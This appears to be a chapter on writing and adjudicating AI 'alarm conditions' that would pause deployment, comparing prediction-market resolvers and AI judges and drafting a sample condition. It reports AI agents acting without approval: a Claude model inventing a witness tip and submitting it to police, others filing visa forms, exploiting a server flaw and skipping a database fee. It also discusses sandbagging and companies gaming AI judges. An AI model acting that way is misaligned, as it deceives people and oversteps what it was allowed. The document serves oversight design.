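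The market's rules did not define a suit. According to Polymarket Guide, the voters took the word to mean a Western-style suit, with jacket and trousers cut from the same cloth. They then applied this definition to other markets with the same criteria, even if more of the press later called his clothes a suit. An alarm condition can acquire a meaning in the same way. If a company rules that slowing a monitor doesn't count as disabling it, that ruling will probably apply to the next case too, so outsiders should be able to challenge it even if the first incident was trivial.

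UMA's voters don't have to give reasons, and their decisions aren't always consistent. The archive compares two 2025 markets whose rules both allowed resolution by "a consensus of credible reporting." In one, about a car race in Detroit, voters insisted on waiting for the official result. In the other, about the Democratic primary for mayor of New York, press reports were enough and nobody disputed the answer. Either approach could be reasonable, but without written reasons a trader can't tell which one will apply next time.

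A larger dispute followed in June 2026, when a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled because the two countries had announced an interim agreement but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine token holders controlled half of the voting power. Because the holders are anonymous, traders can't tell whether the people judging a market have bet on it. In July, a lawsuit alleged that Polymarket's process for determining the truth is open to manipulation, according to Vigna (2026) in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

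*SoK* lists several remedies, such as secret ballots, smaller panels chosen for their expertise, and appeals to larger panels with higher bonds or fees, which make a decision more expensive to capture. Most of these would suit an alarm condition better than a token vote. Nobody should be able to buy influence over whether an AI company has to pause, and the company's own investors would have the strongest motive to try.

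### AI systems as judges

An AI system has no money on the outcome and works in minutes, so several groups have tested AI as a resolver. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of them with a different prompt. When the three disagreed, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided. The system made four mistakes when checked against the expert's careful answers to 100 questions, and the researchers estimated its error rate at 4.9 percent.

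The system was weak at recognizing when a question had no proper answer. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions should be annulled, and the system annulled only one of them. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the full set of 1,499, because they tended to trust short search excerpts without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. For an alarm condition, this weakness is worse than the overall error rate suggests, because the cases people dispute are mostly unclear ones, and the system was likely to answer those with a confident yes or no.

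Scores were lower on harder questions. Kota gave three cheaper models 1,189 Kalshi questions and the same search results. The best single model was right 82.42 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.43 percent of the time. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to about 76 percent, because confidently wrong models persuaded the ones that were right. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions and were right on 97.87 percent of those, which implies that the weighted vote was right on about 71 percent of the rest. Accuracy was above 92 percent for sports and finance but below 67 percent for questions about companies, the category closest to an AI alarm condition.

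Adding more models helped little because they tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time. Newer models would surely do better, but three of them could still share a blind spot, as could a human panel whose members all trained in the same laboratory.

Wen and colleagues tested models on 259 disputed Polymarket markets, using only information from before the final vote. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched the outcome of UMA's vote 89.58 percent of the time. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, because a model that correctly disagreed with a mistaken vote would be marked wrong. The models also tried to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in a dispute. The best scored 57 percent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers concluded that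 disputes come mostly from messy events and conflicting reports. Checking an alarm condition's wording in advance is still worthwhile, but it won't identify which conditions people will later dispute.

An alarm condition could specify its AI judge in advance, including the exact model, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for combining the answers. Nobody could then choose a more lenient judge after an incident. Outsiders could also test the judge on invented cases and object to the results before the condition took effect. A company could run the same tests to learn which phrasing in a report leads the judge to answer "not met," so the judge should see the underlying records as well as the company's summary.

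An AI model used as a judge will become outdated, and its maker may withdraw it. If the alarm condition allows "the latest version," the maker can change the judge, even when its own conduct is being judged. An outside body could keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, which would prevent both withdrawal and changes by the maker, though such models usually lag the best closed ones. An AI judge seems most useful as a first check that refers a case to people unless there is unanimous, confident agreement.

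### When one of the parties decides

Under the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the decision on whether AGI had been reached lay first with OpenAI's own board. It then depended on a profit figure, which accountants could largely check but which has little to do with intelligence, and finally went to the expert panel. OpenAI made no declaration in the six months before the companies dropped the arrangement, so the panel had nothing to verify.

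Each change made Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's opinion. Microsoft won these changes because it was a party to the contract, had billions of dollars at stake and could refuse to sign. The people an alarm condition protects seldom have that power, so nobody negotiates on their behalf when the company makes itself the judge.

Anthropic decides whether its own thresholds have been met. METR's review of the research threshold had no formal effect, and the matter ended when Anthropic changed its answer in November. Polymarket's voters would have settled it in less than a week, though with less evidence and possibly a worse result.

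Its thresholds for biological weapons leave even more to judgment, since neither the quick tests nor the slow laboratory trials gave a clear answer. When the evidence is inconclusive, the verdict depends mainly on who decides and which side has the burden of proof. A company that must show its model is safe will conclude that the threshold has been reached sooner than one that waits for proof of danger, even if both use the same tests.

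What an outside evaluator can see and publish depends on the terms of its access. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, which is far more than a Polymarket voter gets, but readers had to trust METR's summary of it. That is better than trusting the company alone, but it would be better still if the evaluator could always publish a plain answer to the condition's question, which the company could not redact, along with the number of removed passages and the reason for each. The company also needs a deadline for objecting to a report, or it could delay publication until a newer model had made the report irrelevant.

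### What an alarm condition needs from its judge

The table compares these resolvers. The company row is based on Anthropic and the evaluator row on METR. The AI row assumes a model and prompt fixed in advance.

| Who decides | Stake in the outcome | Access to evidence | Deadline | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus staff | None obvious | Public sources | Not fixed | Sometimes | Staff can reverse a mistake |
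| Resolution Council | Depends on members | Public sources and members' knowledge | Not fixed | Not required | None specified |
| Manifold creator | May have bet | Public sources | Not fixed | Optional | Complaints to the creator or site |
| Kalshi | Fees and reputation | Sources named in the contract | Depends on the contract | Sometimes | Complaint to the regulator |
| UMA voters | May have bet | Public sources | 4–6 days | Not required | None after the vote |
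| AI judge | None of its own | Whatever it can search or receives | Minutes | Automatic | Human review, if the text allows it |
| Company | Large | Complete | Set by the company | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Outside evaluator | Needs the company's cooperation | What the company shows | Set by agreement | Yes, with redactions | Can't overrule the company |

The company has the best access but also the largest stake in the outcome, while resolvers with little stake mostly see only public information. An alarm condition needs a judge who has the company's access but is as indifferent to the answer as Metaculus staff. It also needs a deadline as firm as UMA's, explanations as full as METR's, and an appeal to someone other than the original judge.

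Alarm conditions could borrow UMA's sequence of proposal, challenge and vote. The company would propose a verdict in writing by a fixed date, and a named evaluator with access to the same records would have, say, two weeks to dispute it. Any dispute would go to a panel of three or five people, named in advance along with substitutes. They would see the same records, write down their views before discussing them, and publish a ruling with any dissents. The company could pay them a fee set beforehand that did not depend on the result. Either side could appeal once, to a larger panel, if new evidence appeared.

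An alarm condition has far fewer potential challengers than a Polymarket proposal, so its challenge stage can't simply copy Polymarket's. In November 2025, 39 addresses disputed Polymarket proposals. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of noticing a given mistake, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.9³⁹, or about 98 percent. A single evaluator who catches 60 percent of false reports misses 40 percent. Polymarket can treat two hours of silence as agreement because so many people could have objected. An alarm condition should treat silence as agreement only if the evaluator confirms in writing that it saw the records and had time to read them.

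A company will object that the panel could leak its secrets, and that outsiders who don't bear the losses from a pause shouldn't be able to impose one. Security checks and a reading room at the company would reduce the risk of leaks. To address the second objection, the panel could rule only on whether the condition was met. The company would then decide on the response, unless the condition had already specified one. The company could still refuse to pause, but it would have to do so openly and couldn't change the panel's ruling.

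### If only the company has access

Some companies will refuse to give any outsider access. Their employees can then dispute verdicts, as Polymarket's disputers do. If 50 people saw the relevant records and each had a 2 percent chance of objecting to a false verdict, the chance of at least one objection would be about 64 percent. That estimate is probably too high, since colleagues influence one another and many own shares in the company. The condition should let any of them send a dispute to the panel without a manager's approval, and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

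When the company announces a verdict, it could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its test records, a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. A court, regulator or evaluator that gained access to the records years later could then confirm that they had not changed since the announcement, though not that they were complete. The alarm condition should allow a second verdict after such a check.

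Until someone checks, the company should label its verdict as its own unverified judgment, and readers should give it limited weight. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and that a company whose model has crossed it would admit this half the time. If the company reports "not met," the chance that the model has crossed the threshold falls only to about 18 percent:

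(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70) ≈ 0.18

If an evaluator would expose 60 percent of false reports and never object to a true one, an undisputed "not met" lowers the chance that the report is false to about 8 percent.

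## Drafting and testing one AI alarm condition

After an incident, a company could interpret almost every phrase of the condition "If an AI agent causes serious harm on its own, deployment should pause" in its own favor, even though many people would agree to it. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as filling in web forms or running programs, as well as producing text. A stronger version of the condition has to replace the phrases one at a time.

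### Rewriting the sentence

The phrase "on its own" causes the most trouble. Almost every agent works on a task that a person assigned, so a company could truthfully say that its agent wasn't acting on its own. The draft below instead depends on whether any person instructed or approved the harmful action, and an assigned task alone doesn't exempt an incident. The draft also ignores what the agent believed. Anthropic investigated a series of security incidents and found that its Claude models had tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. A company could present a similar incident as an innocent mistake by a model that thought it was in a simulation, but the damage would be the same.

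"Deployment" could exclude an agent that the company was only testing, and "an AI agent" doesn't say whose. One line on scope settles both.

The draft replaces "serious" with a death or a loss of $10 million in a single event. A condition based on a rate of incidents would need a count of everything the agents did, which only the company has. The draft counts losses before anyone recovers the money, so the company can't subtract refunds. It also adds up all the harm from one task, so the company can't split a large incident into small ones. The $10 million figure is a judgment. McCaslin and colleagues used $5 million in their question about developers having to disable an AI, but the response here is to withdraw a product that people depend on, which justifies a higher threshold.

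The word "causes" would let a company blame a customer's weak password or a faulty sandbox. The draft instead uses a but-for test, which is met if the harm would not have happened without the agent's action. The draft dates an incident by the day the agent acted, so a company can't dismiss the incident as old because it found out late.

The original sentence has nothing on evidence, judges or later changes. The table shows what a company could say as a result.

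| Missing clause | What a company could say | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Source and fallback | "We have nothing to report." | A report within 14 days, no new models while it is late, and other evidence allowed |
| Purpose | "This isn't what we were worried about." | A stated purpose that can settle unclear wording but not overturn clear wording |
| Resolver and deadline | "Our review is continuing." | A ruling by a named evaluator within 30 days, or the condition counts as met |
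| Default for unclear cases | "It's too early to say." | A response while the evaluator decides, if the chance is at least 10 percent |
| Amendment rule | "The current version doesn't cover this." | Twelve months' notice for any change that makes the condition harder to meet |

"Pause" needs the most detail. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar shows how many things the word can mean. After its own incident, OpenAI isolated the model involved and put its largest planned training run on hold. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR had finished its review. A company that had promised only to "pause" could choose the least demanding of these measures. It could also stop for an afternoon, or relaunch the same model under a new name.

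The following text is this reference's own illustration, and no company has adopted it.

1. Scope. This condition covers every AI model the company has developed, whoever runs it, in testing or in use.
2. Event. The condition is met if an AI agent takes an action that no person instructed or approved, and the action causes serious harm in a single event. An assigned task does not excuse the action. All harm from one task is one event.
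3. Serious harm. At least one person dies, or people and organizations outside the company lose at least 10 million US dollars in total, at 2026 prices, before any recovery, repayment or insurance.
4. Cause. An action causes harm if the harm would not have happened without it, even if weak security or human error contributed.
5. Dates. The agent must act on or after January 1, 2027 (UTC). The date of discovery does not matter.
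6. Evidence. Within 14 days of learning of a possible event, the company publishes a report and gives the evaluator its records. While the report is late, the company releases no new models. The evaluator may also use any other evidence.
7. Purpose. This condition is meant to detect agents that do serious damage nobody asked for. The purpose may settle unclear wording but may not overturn clear wording.
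8. Ruling. The evaluator named in the annex rules within 30 days of the report's due date. If no ruling appears on time, the condition counts as met. Either side may appeal once to the panel named in the annex.
9. Unclear cases. If the evaluator sees at least a 10 percent chance that the condition was met, the response begins immediately and lasts until the ruling.
10. Changes. A change that makes the condition harder to meet takes effect 12 months after publication and never applies to earlier actions.
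11. Response. Within 48 hours, the company stops offering and using the model and later models in the same product line, except to investigate. It may resume when the evaluator confirms that they no longer take the same action in tests.

### Three events from 2026

The tests below assume that this text was already in force at the start of 2026 and bound the developer of each AI system involved.

On October 9, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the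 form on July 18. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police later found the tip, which had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

Another model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. An official told them that the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic also reported that a model used a flaw in a university's server to run commands on it, and that another queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

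People would have argued over whether these events met the original sentence. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* described the agents as "acting on their own," which is almost the sentence's wording. The police stressed how serious it was for a machine to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide, while Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact." The draft avoids that argument. It was not met because nobody died and nobody reported losses near $10 million.

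That answer is clear but not entirely reassuring, because clause 3 counts only deaths and money. If the police had believed the tip and jailed an innocent man for a month, the condition would still not have been met.

Another weakness of clause 6 is that it sets a deadline for reporting what the company already knows but gives it no reason to look for incidents. Anthropic discovered the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and published its report 11 days later. It would therefore have met the clause's 14-day deadline, even though the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. A separate duty to review agents' logs within 30 days would have exposed the tip by August 17.

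The response clause also nearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger recorded that Anthropic announced a replacement, Claude Haiku 5.5, on October 7, two days before the report. Withdrawing only Haiku 4.5 would have affected the company very little by then, so clause 11 includes later models in the same product line.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29 was far larger. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) both summarize the company's account. The amounts differ because AsiaOne's is in Singapore dollars, which is a good reason for clause 3 to name a currency. In June, an engineer downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. In September, another engineer, who was looking for a job, had several interviews with a fictitious company and then downloaded a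 coding test that contained malware. On October 20, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they spent almost four hours moving cryptocurrency out. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

The harm clause works well here because it specifies losses before recovery. Without that wording, a company could choose whichever figure suited it. Binance reported that about $2.85 billion of the $6.3 billion had been frozen or intercepted, which leaves $3.45 billion, and its promise to repay customers would leave them with no loss. It is much less clear whether the AI tool caused the theft, because neither account explains what the tool did, and the attackers might have found another way in.

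Under the event clause, the condition was not met because the attackers, who are people, directed the tool. This is the intended result, since the condition is about damage nobody asked for. Anyone worried about criminals hijacking AI tools would need a different condition. If evidence had emerged that the tool went well beyond the attackers' instructions, the evaluator would have had to investigate.

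In November, a string of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA), as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. The aviation outage grounded flights for hours. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. But AI tools are finding security flaws quickly, organizations are racing to patch them, and the patches can cause failures. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

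A critic could apply the but-for test to the NSA outage. If an AI hadn't found the flaw, nobody would have installed the patch, and the system would have kept running. The draft condition is still clear if people asked the AI to look for flaws, because the event clause then excludes its findings. The fault that grounded flights almost certainly cost airlines more than $10 million, but there is no evidence that AI was involved in it.

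| Event | Did an agent act without instruction or approval? | Was the harm large enough? | Would it have happened anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip and visa forms | Probably | No | No | Not met |
| Binance theft | No, as far as anyone has reported | Yes | Unclear | Not met |
| NSA outage | No, if people asked for the search | Unknown | Probably not | Not met |

All three results are "not met," so these events don't show that the condition would ever fire. They also barely test the event clause, because the harm was too small in the one case where an agent probably did act without approval.

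### Two invented cases and one revision

In the first invented case, a distributor asks an agent to cut the electricity bill at its warehouses. A manager ticks a box that approves all the agent's actions in advance. Overnight, the agent switches off the refrigeration and ruins $14 million worth of vaccines. Careful readers would disagree about whether the manager's advance approval covered switching off the refrigeration.

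In the other case, an agent translating a software manual notices a security flaw in a system that dispatches ambulances. Nobody asked it to look for flaws, but it emails the software's maker an accurate warning. The maker rushes out a patch, the system fails for an hour, and a patient dies waiting for an ambulance. Without the email, the patient would have lived, so a literal reader of clause 4 would say the condition was met. Another reader would say that the agent did something useful and the maker botched the repair.

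Neither reader is being unreasonable in either case. Under clause 9, both cases would also trigger a provisional response, so a company could have to withdraw a model because it had sent a helpful email. Developers would then have a reason to train their agents to keep quiet about flaws. The revision adds a sentence to each of two clauses:

- Clause 2: "Permission given in advance for actions in general is not approval."
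- Clause 4: "Harm does not count if it depended on a later action by someone who knew what the agent had done and was not acting under a threat from it."

The ruined vaccines now meet the condition, and the ambulance case doesn't. The addition to clause 4 also distinguishes false warnings from true ones. If the police had acted on the agent's made-up homicide tip and shot someone, the death would count, because the officers wouldn't have known the tip was made up. Because of the word "later", the distributor's AI supplier can't argue that the loss of the vaccines depended on the manager ticking the box.

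The new clause 2 also rules out an argument Anthropic could have made in the real case, that asking a model to perform example tasks on web pages amounted to approving whatever forms it submitted. The harm would still have been too small to meet the condition.

This makes the developer answerable for customers who choose to supervise nothing. Many people will choose that option, because approving every step defeats much of the purpose of an agent, so more accidents will count against the developer. The developer might respond by removing the option, which would annoy careful customers too.

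The change to clause 4 excludes a more important case. Suppose an agent gives a user accurate instructions for making a poison, which the user never asked for, and the user kills someone. The first version would have counted the death, but the new one doesn't, because the user knew what the agent had done. Someone who wants to cover dangerous advice has to write a separate condition, as with Karnofsky's tripwire for biological weapons. It is also unclear how the new sentence applies if the software's maker believed that a person sent the email.

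Under the forecasting dictionary's version rules, the addition to clause 4 is arguably a major change, because it reverses a result that a literal reading had settled. If the company had already adopted the text, clause 10 would have delayed the addition for 12 months, and the helpful agent would have stayed a liability until then. Drafters should therefore test the text on as many invented cases as they can before the company adopts it.

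### A published question on AI misbehavior

*Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* is one attempt by forecasters to define AI misbehavior without requiring any harm. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can, for example to appear safe enough to release. The question belongs to a long set of AI questions whose opening doesn't name an author, so if the wording is unclear, a reader can't easily find out whose intention to consult. The draft condition reduces that problem by stating its purpose in the text.

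The question resolves Yes if any of five AI companies or four auditors confirms that a leading model sandbagged during an evaluation between February 13, 2026 and December 31, 2027. The source must explicitly state that the model underperformed intentionally or strategically. Cases don't count if someone told the model to underperform or to act out a scenario in which doing well has bad consequences.

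These rules are usefully stricter than the draft's in that they specify which instructions disqualify an event, while the draft uses only the words "instructed or approved." The question could also produce a warning before anybody gets hurt, which the draft can't do.

The question depends much more on motives, though, because the model must be pursuing a hidden goal. That raises the same difficulty Metaculus found in asking whether an AI has a goal its creators didn't supply. A company that described a result as "anomalously low performance, cause unknown" would not have confirmed a hidden goal. The question also accepts unambiguous private confirmation, which an outside reader could not check.

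If nobody confirms a case by the deadline, the question resolves No, but that answer would mean little. According to the question's background, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had not yet detected unprompted sandbagging in more than 2,700 transcripts, and that it had no reliable way to detect it. The question also has no rule for successors to its four named auditors, one of which, the US AI Safety Institute, changed its name in 2025.

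The false homicide tip would meet neither condition. It caused too little harm for the draft, and inventing a witness statement isn't underperformance. Sets of narrow questions can cover some of these gaps, but two conditions chosen separately may miss the same event.

### Posting the condition as a live question

The company could also post the draft on a forecasting platform and ask whether anything will meet it before a date such as January 1, 2029. Forecasters with points at stake would have a reason to ask about blanket approvals or helpful emails. On Metaculus, the company could collect these objections before the question opened, then revise the condition before adopting it.

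The forecast would also show how close the event seems. If the probability rose from 3 to 15 percent over a few months, the company could arrange substitutes for customers who depend on the model, which would make a pause cheaper and easier to carry out.

A platform could ask forecasters both whether public evidence will show an event that fits the text and whether the evaluator will rule that the condition was met. Suppose the forecasts were 12 and 7 percent. If forecasters expected no false alarms, they would be predicting that about two in five real events would not lead to such a ruling. The gap would be an unusually direct measure of how much they trust the arrangement.

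The posted version would need to resolve some time after the deadline for events, because incidents can take months to surface. The false tip took 72 days, and the visa application from May took about four months. If the question covered actions through the end of 2028, resolving it in January 2029 would miss incidents from late 2028, but waiting until July would catch most of them.

Metaculus might refuse the question. Its rules say that questions typically shouldn't concern harmful acts. If the stakes were high enough for someone to interfere in real events to change the outcome, the interference shouldn't be illegal or harmful in itself. Causing a death or a $10 million loss would be. Metaculus also bars questions that predict the deaths of individuals or even small groups, and asks writers to treat death in aggregate or hypothetically. A threshold of one death might break that rule even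 though the text names nobody. The same rules apply to private questions, so the company couldn't avoid them by limiting access.

Moderators can make an exception for a prediction that is clearly of wide public interest, and there is a decent case that this one qualifies. The event clause also weakens the incentive to cause harm, because destruction that a saboteur told an agent to carry out wouldn't count unless the saboteur hid the instruction. The company could propose a version without the death threshold, but the forecast would then cover only part of the condition.

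Metaculus limits the time for resolving a question to 15 minutes unless it considers the subject important enough for the extra work. Nobody can establish a $10 million loss in 15 minutes, so without an exception the question would probably have to use the evaluator's published ruling as its source. That would remove the separate check on public evidence.

Forecasts of rare events are also imprecise. On Metaculus's baseline score, a forecast of 1 percent earns about 99 points if nothing happens, and a forecast of 3 percent earns about 96. That three-point difference gives forecasters little reason to do the research needed to tell the two risks apart, although one is three times the other. A company could still quote "2 percent" as if it were a measurement and argue that the condition no longer deserves the money spent on evaluators.

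A real-money market would attract more scrutiny but create worse incentives. An employee who knew about an undisclosed incident could profit from it, and a trader who spotted a gap in the wording might stay silent and bet on it. To find gaps, the company could instead pay outsiders a fixed reward for each invented case on which a panel of readers disagrees. That would cost little and break no platform's rules, but it wouldn't produce a forecast.
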